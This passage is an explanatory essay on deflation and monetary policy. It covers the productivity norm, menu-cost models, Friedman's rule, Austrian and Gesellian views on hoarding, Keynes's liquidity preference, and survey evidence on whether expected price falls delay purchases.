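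Sumner is cautious mainly because of those costs. If average wages are flat, workers in declining trades have to accept pay cuts in dollars, and he thinks they would resist. Selgin expects them to move to growing industries instead, but Sumner doubts that labour markets work so smoothly. He also worried that central banks didn't know how to fight a recession with interest rates near zero, as in Japan. So he proposed that central banks first adopt a target path for total spending or wages, and then set policy using forecasts of it. After that they could let inflation vary with productivity around an average of zero, and only then try mild deflation.

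A fixed target for spending growth can lead to high inflation if real growth slows over the long run. In a passage quoted in Sumner's *Basil Halperin's critique of NGDP targeting*, the economist Basil Halperin imagines that Japan had adopted a 9.5% target three decades earlier, when its economy was growing fast. Because real growth has since fallen to about zero, inflation would be approaching 10%. Selgin's formula would correct part of this, because it lowers the target when the workforce or investment grows more slowly. By design, it would not correct for slower productivity growth, which would still raise inflation.

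### A model of the cost of changing prices

Halperin has since become one of the main defenders of this family of policies. Caratelli and Halperin (2025), in *Optimal Monetary Policy Under Menu Costs*, turned Selgin's count of price changes into a formal model. Firms in the model can change a price whenever they like, but they have to pay staff for extra hours to do it. Wages are fully flexible, and the central bank sets them indirectly through the quantity of money. With ten equal sectors, the argument runs as follows:

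1. At the start, all sectors are equally productive and every price is $1.
2. Productivity in one sector rises 25%. Its goods now cost 80 cents to make, so they should become 20% cheaper than other goods.
3. If the central bank holds total spending and wages steady, costs in the other nine sectors stay at $1 and those firms leave their prices alone. Only the improved sector pays to change its price. The price level falls 2.2% and output rises 2.3%.
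4. If the central bank holds the price level steady instead, it has to raise spending and wages by 2.3%. The other nine sectors raise their prices to about $1.02, and the improved sector cuts its price to about 82 cents.
5. The improved sector's goods are 20% cheaper than the others either way, and people consume the same things. But in step 4, ten sectors have paid to change their prices instead of one.

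When an improvement is small, the best policy is for nobody to change a price, because the gain wouldn't make up for the work of changing prices. The paper's formulas imply that the price cut in this example is worth making only if it takes less than about 2% of the sector's working hours.

The standard model of sticky prices supports stable inflation because it makes a different assumption, named after the economist Guillermo Calvo. Firms can't choose when to change their prices, and each has a fixed chance of being allowed to. After the 25% improvement, some firms in the sector would charge 80 cents while identical rivals were stuck at $1, and buyers would switch to the cheaper firms. The harm grows faster than the gap between prices, so small gaps everywhere do less damage than a large gap in one sector. By raising wages a little, the central bank narrows the large gap and creates small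 ones elsewhere.

The menu-cost assumption seems more realistic. In the interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin told David Beckworth that firms changed prices more often during the pandemic, as they would if they could choose when to pay the cost of changing them. He also said that economists still disagree about which assumption is better.

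To measure the gain, Caratelli and Halperin built a larger, six-sector version of the model and fitted it to American data. They compared a central bank that stabilises wages with one that stabilises inflation, using productivity swings that match the fluctuations in US industrial production from 1984 to 2019. Stabilising wages was worth as much to households as a permanent 0.32% rise in consumption, or $192 a year for a household that spends $60,000. In the model, firms spend about 1% of revenue on changing prices, in line with the few direct measurements, which range from 0.6% at a drugstore chain to 1.2% at an industrial manufacturer. If electronic shelf labels make price changes nearly free, the gain should shrink.

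The 0.32% measures the benefit of letting inflation respond to productivity shocks, not what a country would gain from steady deflation. A central bank could let inflation respond in this way while keeping the average at 2%. If productivity rises equally in every sector, zero inflation is best even in this model. Research on the best average rate tends to favour higher inflation. Karadi, Nakov and colleagues list several studies in which menu costs raise the best inflation target. *Downward nominal wage rigidity and the optimal inflation target* puts it above 3% under a broad range of assumptions when workers resist pay cuts.

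The case for letting inflation respond rests on more than menu costs. Caratelli and Halperin cite separate lines of research on sticky wages, debts fixed in money and people's imperfect information about the economy, which all support letting prices fall when output rises. Halperin told Beckworth that Selgin's book had anticipated most of these results. He added that each line of research implies a slightly different policy, and that he knew of no study comparing them all directly. Sumner (2026), in *Basil Halperin on eclectically optimal policy*, praised this approach because a central bank can't be sure which of these problems matters most.

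### Friedman's rule

Friedman's argument for deflation has nothing to do with productivity. It concerns the waste that occurs when people try to avoid holding money:

1. Someone who holds another $100 in cash for a year gives up the interest on $100, so the cost to that person is the nominal interest rate.
2. Supplying another $100 of paper money costs society almost nothing.
3. If the nominal rate is above zero, people therefore hold less cash than would be efficient, and spend time and trouble managing with less.
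4. This waste disappears when the nominal rate is zero.
5. The nominal rate equals the real rate plus expected inflation, so it is zero when prices fall at the real interest rate.

If the real interest rate is 3%, prices have to fall about 3% a year for holding money to cost nothing. A $100 note then gains about 3% a year in purchasing power, the same as a safe bond that pays no nominal interest.

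The benefit is small when interest rates are already low. Suppose a household holds $1,000 in cash when the nominal rate is 3% and would hold $1,200 if the rate were zero. It gives up $30 a year in interest on the $1,000, but this is a transfer to the government, which has borrowed the $1,000 interest-free. The waste comes from the extra $200 the household chooses not to hold. Each of those dollars would have provided between zero and 3 cents of convenience a year, so the total loss is about $3 a year.

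But deflation also causes problems because prices don't adjust immediately. If firms change prices once a year and the price level falls 3% a year, a firm about to cut its price charges almost 3% more than one that has just done so. Buyers then switch between firms even when the firms' costs are the same. If firms change prices more often to avoid this, they incur more menu costs. Neither problem arises with zero inflation and no changes in relative costs.

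Each kind of loss is tiny near its own ideal rate and grows more than proportionally as policy moves away from that rate, so the best compromise lies between Friedman's rate and zero. It is usually much closer to zero, because sticky prices affect most of what people buy, while the $3 loss comes only from how they hold a small part of their wealth. For a household that spends $60,000 a year, a misallocation worth 0.1% of spending would cost $60. Caratelli and Halperin's welfare calculation omits the convenience of holding money.

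Selgin objects to deflation faster than productivity growth because the average dollar earnings of labour and capital then have to fall. In the table, wages are flat and the earnings of each unit of capital fall 3%. He doubts that larger cash holdings are worth this disruption, and notes that a country could also reach Friedman's goal without deflation by paying interest on money, which is easy for bank deposits but awkward for banknotes. Friedman treated the rule as a theoretical ideal, but for years afterwards he recommended policies aimed at roughly zero inflation.

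### Fixing the quantity of money

Members of the Austrian school, a tradition in economics that began in Vienna in the 1870s, disagree about money, but many of its modern followers want a money supply that no government can increase. Murray Rothbard, an American economist who did much to popularise this view, held that any quantity of money will do once prices have adjusted to it. If output doubles and the quantity of money doesn't, each unit buys about twice as much and people can trade just as well as before. A reader using the name saifedean made the same case in a comment under Sumner's 2009 post, writing that "any quantity of gold is enough" as long as the authorities don't issue money beyond it.

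Austrians have two main objections to creating more money. New money always reaches somebody first, and the first recipients spend it before prices have risen, at the expense of those who receive it later. New money also usually enters through bank lending, which pushes interest rates below the level that people's saving would support. Firms then begin long projects that they can't profitably finish, causing a boom followed by a slump. Friedrich Hayek, the best-known Austrian economist, developed this theory around 1930.

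Bitcoin comes close to putting the idea into practice. Its software limits the total to 21 million coins, most of which already exist, and supply now grows less than 1% a year. Supporters value the limit because they don't have to trust anyone to respect it. If a whole economy used a currency with a fixed supply and its output grew 4% a year, prices would fall about 4% a year at constant velocity, faster than under Friedman's rule in the table. Jeff Booth calls for letting prices fall at their natural rate, which has a definite meaning here because nobody chooses monetary policy when the quantity of money is fixed.

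Selgin agrees with the Austrians that new money distorts interest rates and relative prices when a central bank creates it to stop productivity from lowering prices. But unlike them, he wants the central bank to create enough money to keep total spending on its path if people start to hold more money and spend less. In the early 1930s, he writes, Austrian economists argued against monetary expansion even when it would only have stopped spending from collapsing. He thinks this discredited the sound case for falling prices in normal times.

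A strictly fixed quantity of money would have prevented part of that collapse, since the American money stock shrank 35% between 1930 and 1933. But people also spent each dollar less often, which a fixed quantity would not have prevented.

### When people want to hold more money

Suppose people hold $200 and spend each dollar five times a year, so total spending is $1,000. Then a banking scare makes them cautious, and they spend each dollar only 4.75 times a year.

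With a fixed quantity of money, spending falls to $950. Once every price and wage has dropped 5%, the same $200 buys what about $210.50 used to buy. People have the extra purchasing power they wanted, and output can return to its old level. This is the Austrian answer to the charge that money is too scarce, and it correctly describes the end point. But firms lay people off while prices and wages are still adjusting, and debts don't drop at all.

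Under the productivity norm, the central bank creates about $10.50, and spending stays at $1,000. People again hold what $210.50 used to buy, but no price or wage has to change. The Austrian objection that new money distorts the economy is weaker here, because people want to hold the extra money. Without the new money, spending would fall, which would also distort the economy by hitting some firms before others.

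Austrians have a better practical objection. A central bank can't observe the demand for money directly, and one with the power to offset hoarding can also create money for other reasons. Data on total spending arrive late, so the central bank would sometimes add too much money or too little. The strength of this objection depends on whether such errors do more harm than letting prices and wages adjust to every change in velocity. For a fall as severe as that of the early 1930s, Selgin's argument seems much stronger.

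Friedman's rule also requires the central bank to create money to stop spending from falling 5%, because that fall would push prices off their planned path. If people want to swap bonds for cash, the central bank can easily buy the bonds, at little cost because neither asset pays interest. But if people want to save more and buy less, it can't encourage spending by cutting the nominal rate, which is already zero. It would have to promise higher prices later or rely on the Treasury to hand out money. In the table, the productivity norm leaves room to cut rates by only 1 percentage point. Selgin replies that fast productivity growth would normally raise the real rate and leave more room, but Sumner doubts that this holds for government bonds.

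Selgin would prefer to take the decision away from central bankers. Under what he calls free banking, private banks issue their own notes and choose how much base money, the money that the central bank issues, to keep for settling payments with each other. When people spend less, fewer payments pass between banks, so the banks need less base money and can lend more. They do so until total spending is back near its old level. A computer could then set the quantity of base money by a simple rule. The mechanism works only if people hoard the banks' notes and deposits. If they hoard base money, as people with gold coins or bitcoins can, they drain the banks' reserves and lending shrinks.

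Sumner wrote that he would be "terrified" to stake his reputation on this plan, because banks' demand for reserves may not stay in step with total spending. Selgin concedes that new payment technology could cause the two to diverge. He expects such changes to come slowly and to reduce the need for reserves, so the likely error is occasional inflation. He considers that a smaller risk than central banks' tendency to create too much money.

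## Whether falling prices make people hold money instead of capital

People who say that deflation makes the rich "hoard capital" may mean any of four things, and deflation doesn't cause all of them. The table uses the example of a baker with $10,000 to spare.

| Meaning | Example | Could deflation cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Holding idle money | The baker keeps the $10,000 in a safe | Yes, if lending pays little or nothing more than cash |
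| Saving more | The baker skips a holiday and buys a bond | Only if it changes the real return on saving |
| Not building new capital | The baker decides against a new oven | Yes, if the oven would earn less than cash, or if customers spend less |
| Owning much of the existing capital | The baker buys the bakery across the street | Not by making cash attractive, though a surprise deflation enriches lenders |

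Economists usually use "hoarding" to mean holding idle money, which is easy to confuse with saving. A baker who skips a holiday to save $10,000 has saved the same amount whether the money stays in cash or goes into a bond. But if the baker buys a bond, the seller gets the $10,000 and can build something with it. The British economist John Maynard Keynes built his theory of interest on this distinction in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936). Someone who keeps savings in cash earns no interest, despite having saved as much as someone who lends. Keynes therefore described interest as the reward for not hoarding, whereas earlier economists had described it as the reward for not spending.

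Extra saving can hurt business too. Keynes compared an act of saving to a decision not to have dinner today. The restaurant loses a customer, and the saver doesn't order a later dinner, which would give another firm a reason to invest. But expected deflation doesn't obviously make people save more, because the real return on saving stays the same if the nominal interest rate falls as much as expected inflation.

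Concentrated ownership has more to do with unexpected price changes than with hoarding. In *Social Consequences of Changes in the Value of Money* (1923), Keynes examined holders of Consols, British government bonds that paid interest indefinitely. Between 1826 and 1896, when prices mostly fell, the price of a Consol rose from 79 to 109. Its yearly interest bought 50% more at the end, even though the government had cut the rate. Keynes thought that over most of history, inflation had eroded old fortunes to the benefit of people starting new businesses. Long deflation would stop that erosion. But borrowers who expected deflation would offer less interest, and a bondholder's gains don't prevent others from investing in factories.

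### The case that money goes on strike

Silvio Gesell was a German merchant in Buenos Aires who took up monetary questions after a financial crisis hit Argentina in the late 1880s. His book *The Natural Economic Order* contains an extreme version of the hoarding objection:

1. Almost all goods lose value while their owners wait. Bread goes stale, iron rusts, and the wheat that Switzerland stored for wartime lost 10% a year.
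2. Gold coins don't decay, so people with money can wait and people with goods can't.
3. People with money therefore part with it only if they expect to get back more than they paid.
4. A merchant buys goods to sell them later. If prices fall in between, the merchant may get back less than the goods cost, and still owes interest on any loan.
5. So when people expect falling prices, they hold on to their money. Spending drops, and prices fall further.

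Gesell concluded that commerce is "mathematically impossible with falling prices" and that economic crises can be prevented only if prices never fall.

The fourth step is true only of fast deflation. Suppose a merchant buys stock for $100 and normally sells it three months later for $110. If prices fall 3% a year, the stock sells for about $109.20. The merchant earns a little less, and can make up the difference by offering the producer a slightly lower price or paying less interest. If prices halved in a year, the stock would sell for about $92.50, and the merchant would do better to keep the $100. The years from 1873 to 1896, when prices fell about 2% a year and output kept growing, are hard to reconcile with the word "impossible".

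Gesell pointed out that after countries adopted the gold standard and prices fell, money piled up in the banks and interest rates sank. He took this as proof that people were withholding money. The proof is weak, because nominal interest rates also fall when lenders and borrowers expect deflation and allow for it.

Some of Gesell's followers have extended the argument to ownership. In *A Market Economy without Capitalism*, Werner Onken argues that the way money works today concentrates money and other capital in few hands. But in Gesell's theory, people with money can demand interest because they can wait, and they can do so whether prices rise or fall, so if interest does concentrate wealth, deflation is not the cause.

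Keynes called Gesell a "strange, unduly neglected prophet" and credited him with seeing that money is peculiar because it costs almost nothing to store. But he thought Gesell had only half a theory of interest, which could explain why interest rates don't fall below zero but not why they are usually above it. Keynes's own explanation was liquidity preference. People like to have money at hand because they can spend it at once on anything, and borrowers must pay them to give this up.

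To compare money with other assets, Keynes added up everything an owner can expect from holding an asset for a year:

total return = yield − carrying cost + liquidity premium + expected change in price

A house has a yield, which is the rent. A stock of wheat has a carrying cost, because it must be stored and protected from mice. Money has neither, but it has a large liquidity premium, which is the value of its convenience to the owner.

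Suppose a house costs $100,000 to build and brings in $5,000 a year in rent, while the convenience of money is worth 1% a year. If people expect the house to sell for $97,000 next year, its total return is 2%, which is better than holding money. If they expect it to sell for $95,000, the return is zero and money is better. Buyers would then pay only about $99,000, because at that price the house returns 1%. As Keynes pointed out, the prices of existing assets always adjust in this way. The owner of an existing house loses $1,000 and the tenants stay where they are. But a builder won't spend $100,000 on a new house that would sell for $99,000. So when people try to move from capital into money, the main effect is that less new capital is produced.

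Attempts to hold more of most assets are self-limiting. When people want more houses, builders supply them, and when people want more land, the price rises until some of them buy other things. Neither happens with money, which Keynes called "a bottomless sink for purchasing power". Private firms can't produce it, and a higher value doesn't make it less useful, because its only use is to buy things.

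In a 2010 post, Paul Krugman described cash in a deflation as an investment with a positive real yield. He added that even people with productive investments in mind may hesitate to borrow, because they would have to repay in dollars worth more than the ones they borrowed. He wrote that low interest rates can offset these effects if the economy is doing well, but that if it is doing badly, even a rate of zero may not be low enough.

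### Two economists reply

Steven Landsburg, who had been defending Friedman's case for deflation on his blog, answered Krugman in *Deflation Followup*. He was puzzled by the claim about borrowers, because he would have expected deflation to make people more eager to hold money and so less willing to lend. He also noted that, by Krugman's own account, the trouble starts only when the nominal interest rate needs to go below zero and can't. Friedman's rule lowers the rate only to zero.

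A reader asked how a central bank could be sure of stopping there. Landsburg answered that it should shrink the money supply at the desired rate and no faster. This assumes that the central bank knows the real interest rate, which changes. If prices fall 3% a year and the real rate that balances saving and investment drops from 3% to 1%, cash earns 2 percentage points more than a loan at the new rate. Friedman's rule leaves no margin for such a drop, while slower deflation leaves some.

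In a different reply, the economist Stephen Williamson accepted that people who expect deflation would rather hold cash than, say, make loans, but argued that this can't go on forever. As the purchasing power of their cash grows, they will eventually want to spend some of it, which stops prices from falling. He wrote in *Deflation Traps* (2010) that deflation at Friedman's rate can last only if the money stock shrinks towards zero in the long run, which he thought the Federal Reserve was committed to preventing.

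Williamson's argument applies to deflation that is faster than output growth. If output grows 3% a year and the money stock is constant, prices fall about 3% a year, and people's cash and incomes both buy about 3% more each year. People then have no more cash relative to their spending than before and no reason to run it down, so this kind of deflation can continue indefinitely.

Even where Williamson is right, the correction may be slow, and people may lose their jobs in the meantime. If cash gains 4% a year in purchasing power and output grows 3%, cash holdings rise by about 1% a year relative to spending and take about 70 years to double. In a slump with no growth, doubling would still take 18 years.

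### When a factory beats cash

An example from Bennett Haselton, one of Landsburg's readers, settles most of the argument. In it, someone can build a factory for $100 and sell its output of 30 widgets a year later, when the factory is worn out. Widgets cost $4 now, and all other prices fall at the same rate as the price of widgets.

| Fall in prices over the year | Widget price next year | Revenue from the factory | Widgets that $100 in cash will buy next year |
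|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $4.00 | $120 | 25 |
| 10% | $3.60 | $108 | 27.8 |
| 16.7% | $3.33 | $100 | 30 |
| 50% | $2.00 | $60 | 50 |

The factory makes 30 widgets whatever happens to prices, and $100 today is worth 25 widgets, so its real return is always 20%. If prices fall by 10%, the purchasing power of cash grows by 11%, so the factory is still the better investment. A lender and a borrower can also still agree on a loan, because the borrower gains at any interest rate below 8% and the lender gains at any rate above zero. The factory stops being worthwhile once prices fall by more than a sixth, because it then brings in less than the $100 it cost.

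So the owner of $100 should build the factory as long as it returns more than zero in dollars. For capital in general, the test is:

real return on capital > rate at which cash gains purchasing power

Capital pays a higher return than money as long as expected deflation is slower than the real return on capital. This is the same as the nominal rate being above zero, since the nominal rate is the real rate minus expected deflation.

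So nothing special happens when inflation turns negative. The economic research group CEPR (2010) criticized reporters for treating zero as a magical line. When interest rates are stuck at zero, a fall in inflation from 1.5% to 0.5% raises the real interest rate by 1 percentage point, as does a fall from 0.5% to −0.5%. When rates are well above zero, neither fall has to raise the real rate.

The important threshold is a nominal rate of zero, because people's reason for holding cash changes there. In *Monetary and Fiscal Counter-Depression Policy* (1959), Harry Gunnison Brown doubted that "liquidity preference" was the right name for delaying purchases in expectation of lower prices. People who hold money for convenience need only a limited amount, perhaps a few weeks' spending, but once cash returns more than everything else, people who hold it for the return would want to put all their wealth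 into it.

### Growth raises both returns

Falling prices raise the real return on holding money, but when prices fall because output is growing, the same growth usually raises the return on capital too. Whether people shift from capital to money depends on which return rises more.

Suppose total spending grows only as fast as the population, so that nominal income per head is constant. If output per head grows at a rate g, a dollar buys g more each year, so cash earns g. The usual formula for the return on capital comes from the theory of saving that the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey published in 1928. Economists call it the Ramsey rule:

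r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real return on capital in an economy where people plan ahead. The letter ρ (rho) measures impatience. If ρ is 1% and people's consumption isn't changing, they want 101 meals next year for giving up 100 now. The letter θ (theta) measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If θ is 1, someone who consumes twice as much values an extra meal half as much. If θ is 0.5, they value it 71% as much, and if θ is 2, only a quarter as much.

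With ρ at 1%, θ at 1 and growth of 2%, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. People expect to consume 2% more next year, so an extra meal then will be worth about 2% less to them than an extra meal now.
2. They also discount next year by 1% because they are impatient.
3. So they give up 100 meals now only if they get about 103 next year.
4. If capital earns more than 3%, they save more and build more of it. Each new machine adds less than the one before, and the return comes down until it reaches 3%.

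Subtracting g, the return on cash, gives the nominal rate:

nominal rate = ρ + (θ − 1)g

The table shows the results when ρ is 1%.

| Growth per head (g) | θ | Capital earns | Cash earns | Nominal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5 | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| 2% | 1 | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| 2% | 2 | 5% | 2% | 3% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 6% | 10% | −4%, which the lower bound rules out |
| 10% | 1 | 11% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 2 | 21% | 10% | 11% |

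If θ is 1 or more, capital returns more than cash however fast the economy grows and prices fall. If θ is below 1, cash returns more once growth exceeds ρ / (1 − θ). That limit is 2% a year when θ is 0.5, and 5% when θ is 0.8. Growth of 10% a year, far above anything a rich country has sustained, could therefore be harmless or make cash the best investment available, depending on θ, which describes people's tastes.

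Economists usually assume that θ is between 1 and 2, or higher, which favours the defenders of falling prices. But with θ at 2 and growth at 2%, the simple rule implies that safe bonds should pay about 5% in real terms, and they have usually paid much less. Either θ is lower than economists think, or the rule leaves out something that lowers safe returns.

### Why risk narrows the margin

The rule's most obvious omission is risk. It treats the return on capital as certain, but machines break down and products fail. Suppose capital earns 5% on average, but its owners would accept a certain 2.5% instead. If prices fall 2% a year, capital's average return is 3 points higher than that of cash, but its advantage after allowing for risk is only half a point. Deflation of 3% would make cash more attractive, even if capital still earned 5% on average.

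The right comparison is therefore between cash and a safe loan, and uncertainty also lowers the return on safe loans. People who worry about the future save more and compete for safe assets. Andy Harless, another of Landsburg's readers, made this point against Friedman. He doubted that the real interest rate on safe loans was positive at the time, because nominal short-term rates were near zero, people still expected some inflation, and unemployment was very high. In such an economy, cash is an attractive alternative to capital even before deflation begins.

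Borrowing narrows the margin further. Keynes noted that when one person lends and another invests, both want compensation for part of the same risk. Suppose prices fall 2% a year, the lender wants an extra 2 percentage points for the risk of default, and the borrower wants another 2 for the risk that the project will disappoint. The borrower has to pay at least 4% in real terms, and won't start a project expected to return less than 6%. Someone investing their own money would accept 4%. Deflation should therefore discourage firms that rely on loans more than firms with their own money.

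Cash is not completely safe either. Its safety depends on why prices fall, so two deflations of 2% a year can create very different incentives to hoard. If the central bank holds spending steady, prices rise in bad years, which makes cash a poor refuge because it loses value just when factories are doing badly. In a demand-driven deflation, cash gains value while firms are losing customers, and this is when people are most tempted to sell everything and hold money.

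### Whether deflation leaves a country with less capital

If deflation raises the return on money, people should want to hold more of it, and they may hold less capital as a result. Economists call this the Mundell–Tobin effect, after Robert Mundell and James Tobin, though both men were writing about inflation. In Tobin's 1965 model, inflation makes money a worse asset, so people hold less of it and more capital. In *Inflation and real interest* (1963), Mundell argued that inflation erodes the value of people's cash, so they feel poorer and save more, which lowers the real interest rate and encourages investment. Deflation would reverse both effects.

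Suppose people want total wealth of $1,000 and keep 10% of it in money, so that $900 is capital. If deflation leads them to keep 12% in money and they still want $1,000 in total, capital falls to $880. This happens because falling prices make people's cash worth more each year, and they count the gain as part of their saving. They then set aside less of their income for machines, and some machines that wear out are not replaced. If capital earns a third of all income, 2.2% less capital means about 0.7% less output.

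Miguel Sidrauski found that deflation need not reduce capital at all. According to Stanley Fischer's *Inflation and Growth*, the basic result of Sidrauski's best-known model, from 1967, is that the growth rate of money has no long-run effect on the capital stock. Families in the model plan their saving over an infinite future. They add capital as long as it earns more than the Ramsey rule requires and run it down if it earns less. That required return depends on impatience, θ and growth, which aren't affected by how fast the central bank creates money, so capital ends up at the same level. Deflation still leads people to hold more cash, but they don't give up capital to do so. In the example, they would keep the $900 of capital and raise their money holdings from $100 to about $123.

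The two results differ because they rest on different assumptions about saving. In a second paper from 1967, Sidrauski used Tobin's assumption that people save a constant share of their income and found, as Tobin had, that inflation leads to more capital. Real households probably fall in between, since most plan for retirement but few plan forever. That would put the loss of capital in the example between zero and 2.2%. Even the larger figure is small next to what a bad recession costs, though these models assume that everyone has a job.

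Taxes could change the size of the effect, or even its direction, because governments tax nominal interest. Suppose the real interest rate is 3% and the tax rate is 30%. With 2% inflation, the nominal rate is 5%, the saver keeps 3.5% after tax, and the real gain is 1.5%. With 2% deflation, the nominal rate is 1%, the saver keeps 0.7%, and the real gain is 2.7%. Deflation therefore raises the after-tax return on saving, which could lead to more capital. But cash also gains 2% in purchasing power, untaxed, so the tax reduces the advantage of lending over hoarding from 1 percentage point to 0.7.

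### What happens to the machines

A banknote in a safe uses up no steel or labour. As Keynes wrote in *Social Consequences of Changes in the Value of Money*, a change in the value of money doesn't change the world's wealth, needs or productive capacity. The public as a whole can't hoard more dollars than exist. When one person adds $10,000 to a safe, other people have $10,000 less between them. Keynes thought the public could change the interest rate by trying to hoard. Trying to hoard can also change how often each dollar gets spent.

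Suppose the baker was about to buy an oven but puts the $10,000 in the safe instead. The factory, steel and workers that would have made the oven are still available. If the central bank responds by creating money and buying bonds, interest rates fall a little, and another baker borrows and orders the oven. The economy ends up with the same number of ovens, but a different baker owns the new one.

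If the central bank doesn't respond, and wages and other costs don't fall, the oven maker lays off staff. Those workers then spend less in other shops, which may cancel their own investments. At the end of the year, the town has fewer ovens than it would have had. The first baker may open the safe the following year and order an oven after all, but that doesn't recover the production lost while the workers were unemployed.

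In 1923, Keynes thought that expectations alone could start this process. A business pays for labor and materials long before it sells the product, so it loses money if prices fall in the meantime. If enough businesses fear falling prices, they cut production, and their fear partly comes true because the people they lay off spend less. Keynes wanted the authorities to act whenever people might start to expect a general rise or fall in prices. His argument supports stable prices, but it is strongest against deflation that businesses can't plan for.

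The central bank's response is also less reliable than the oven example suggests. Keynes warned that new money won't lower interest rates if people's desire to hold money grows faster than the money supply, and that lower rates won't encourage investment if businesses become more pessimistic at the same time.

In the hardest case in the growth table, where output per head grows 10% a year and θ is 0.5, the nominal rate would have to be −4%. Buying bonds would achieve little in that case, because people may leave the new money idle. But the rate has to be that low only because nominal income per head is held constant. If the central bank could get nominal income per head to grow 4% a year, prices would fall about 6% a year, cash and capital would both earn about 6% in real terms, and the nominal rate would be about zero. With slightly faster growth in spending, capital would earn clearly more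 than cash, and prices would still fall more than 5% a year.

Gesell proposed lowering the return on cash directly, with banknotes that keep their value only if the holder regularly buys stamps for them, at a cost of 0.1% a week, or 5.2% a year. In the same hard case, cash would then earn less than 5%, compared with 6% for capital. Keynes thought the idea was sound, but expected people to move into bank deposits, foreign money, jewellery and precious metals. *From Keynes' Liquidity Preference to Gesell's Basic Interest* disputes the defects Keynes found in the plan. Faster growth in spending at least avoids the problem with bank deposits, because it lowers the real return on all dollars, including deposits.

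## Whether buyers postpone purchases when they expect lower prices

Falling prices could also reduce spending by leading buyers to postpone purchases. Someone who expects a washing machine to be cheaper next year may put off buying it, whatever they do with the money in the meantime. This differs from hoarding, which means keeping savings in cash. A household that delays a $1,000 purchase may put the money in a bond, which finances someone else's investment. A hoarder may buy the washing machine without delay and keep the rest of their savings in a safe.

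Suppose a washing machine costs $1,000 and prices fall 2% a year. A household without a working machine would save $20 by waiting a year to buy one, but would spend $260 at a launderette at $5 a week. A household whose old machine still works gives up much less by waiting, so it may well wait. Hardly anyone puts off a meal or a haircut for a year to save 2%.

The household that waits also earns interest on its $1,000. If the real interest rate is 3% and people expect stable prices, the nominal rate is 3%, and waiting a year earns $30. If people expect 2% deflation and the nominal rate drops to 1%, waiting earns $10 in interest and saves $20 on the price, for the same total of $30. So expected deflation gives buyers no extra reason to wait if nominal rates fall by the same amount. It does give them an extra reason if rates are stuck near zero, or if buyers keep their money in an account that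 never paid interest.

### When a firm should wait for a cheaper machine

A firm can compare what a machine would earn this year with its user cost, which is the cost of having it for the year:

user cost = price × (real interest rate + depreciation + expected yearly fall in the machine's relative price)

Depreciation here means wear and tear. Suppose a machine costs $100,000, the real interest rate is 4%, the machine loses 10% of its value to wear each year, and new machines of the same kind get 20% cheaper relative to other goods. A firm that buys now instead of next year gives up $4,000 in interest, loses $10,000 to wear and misses a $20,000 price cut. The machine must earn about $34,000 this year, after running costs, to justify buying it now. (The exact figure is $32,000, because the 10% wear applies to a machine that is worth less by the end of the year.) If the relative price were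 steady, $14,000 would be enough.

A $100,000 machine that would earn $25,000 a year is worth buying at once if its relative price is steady, but not if that price falls 20% a year. Next year the machine costs $80,000 and its user cost is $27,200, still more than it would earn. The year after, it costs $64,000 and its user cost is $21,760, so the firm buys it then.

None of this requires deflation. In every case in the table, the machine gets 20% cheaper relative to other goods, and only the change in the overall price level differs.

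| Price level | Nominal interest rate | Machine's price in dollars | Interest | Wear | Fall in price | User cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2% | 6% | −18% | $6,000 | $10,000 | $18,000 | $34,000 |
| 0% | 4% | −20% | $4,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $34,000 |
| −2% | 2% | −22% | $2,000 | $10,000 | $22,000 | $34,000 |
| −6% | 0% (lower bound) | −26% | $0 | $10,000 | $26,000 | $36,000 |

The firm has the same reason to wait whether the price level rises 2%, stays flat or falls 2%. With 6% deflation, the nominal rate would have to be −2% to keep the real rate at 4%. Because it can't go that low, deflation adds $2,000 to the user cost, a tenth of what the falling relative price adds.

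Bachmann, Berg and Sims (2014), in *Inflation Expectations and Readiness to Spend*, derive a similar expression for durable goods, such as furniture and refrigerators. They show that higher expected inflation makes people want more of these goods if the nominal interest rate stays the same. Surveys come close to testing this, because people interviewed in the same month face similar interest rates but expect different inflation. In an actual deflation, interest rates would usually fall too, so the surveys should, if anything, exaggerate how much people would postpone purchases.

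### What households do

The clearest evidence that people time their purchases comes from a German tax increase. In November 2005, the new government unexpectedly announced that value-added tax, a tax on most purchases, would rise by 3 percentage points in January 2007. *Inflation Expectations and Consumption Expenditure* (D'Acunto, Hoang and Weber, 2015) compared monthly survey answers from 2,000 German households with those of similar households in France, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Soon after the announcement, the share of Germans who called it a good time to buy things like furniture and electronics rose by 3.8 percentage points relative to the other countries. The gap peaked at 34 points in November 2006 and vanished in January 2007, when the higher tax took effect.

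If people hurry to buy before a price rise, they will presumably wait for a price cut they know is coming. But steady deflation gives them a weaker reason to wait. Germany's value-added tax rose from 16% to 19%, which adds about 2.6% to a price overnight if shops pass it all on. With 2% annual deflation, waiting a month saves less than 0.2%, and there is no date after which waiting longer saves nothing more.

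From 2000 to 2013, Germans who expected inflation to increase were about 9% more likely overall than others to call it a good time to buy, but in most years other than 2006 the figure was 5 or 6%. D'Acunto and colleagues roughly estimate that if all Germans had expected higher inflation, spending on durables would have been 4.8% higher. If durables make up a tenth of household spending, that would add about 0.5% to the total. They also found that people who expected deflation were more likely than others to call it a bad time to buy.

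Duca-Radu, Kenny and Reuter (2021), in *Can consumers’ inflation expectations help stabilise the economy?*, found a small effect in the same direction across the euro area. They used about 26,000 survey replies a month from 2003 to 2016 and compared the inflation each person expected with what that person thought inflation was at the time. An expected increase of 1 percentage point raised the chance that someone was ready to make a major purchase by 0.26 percentage points, or by 0.33 points when interest rates were at the lower bound. They estimated that a gradual rise in expected inflation from zero to 2% would add only 0.22 to 0.28% to consumption over three years. A fall from 2% to zero would presumably reduce consumption by about as much.

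French households seem to care more about whether prices will rise than about how fast. Andrade, Gautier and Mengus (2020), in *What Matters in Households’ Inflation Expectations?*, studied a monthly survey of about 2,000 people, more than 30% of whom expected prices to stay about the same. Those who expected inflation of 2 to 3% were 1 percentage point more likely to buy durables that year than those who expected stable prices. Among people who expected some inflation, the exact rate made little difference to whether they bought. Zero inflation is not a special threshold in theory, but households may treat it as one. In that case, going from 2% inflation to stable prices would discourage more purchases than going from 4% to 2%, though a difference of 1 percentage point in the likelihood of buying is small.

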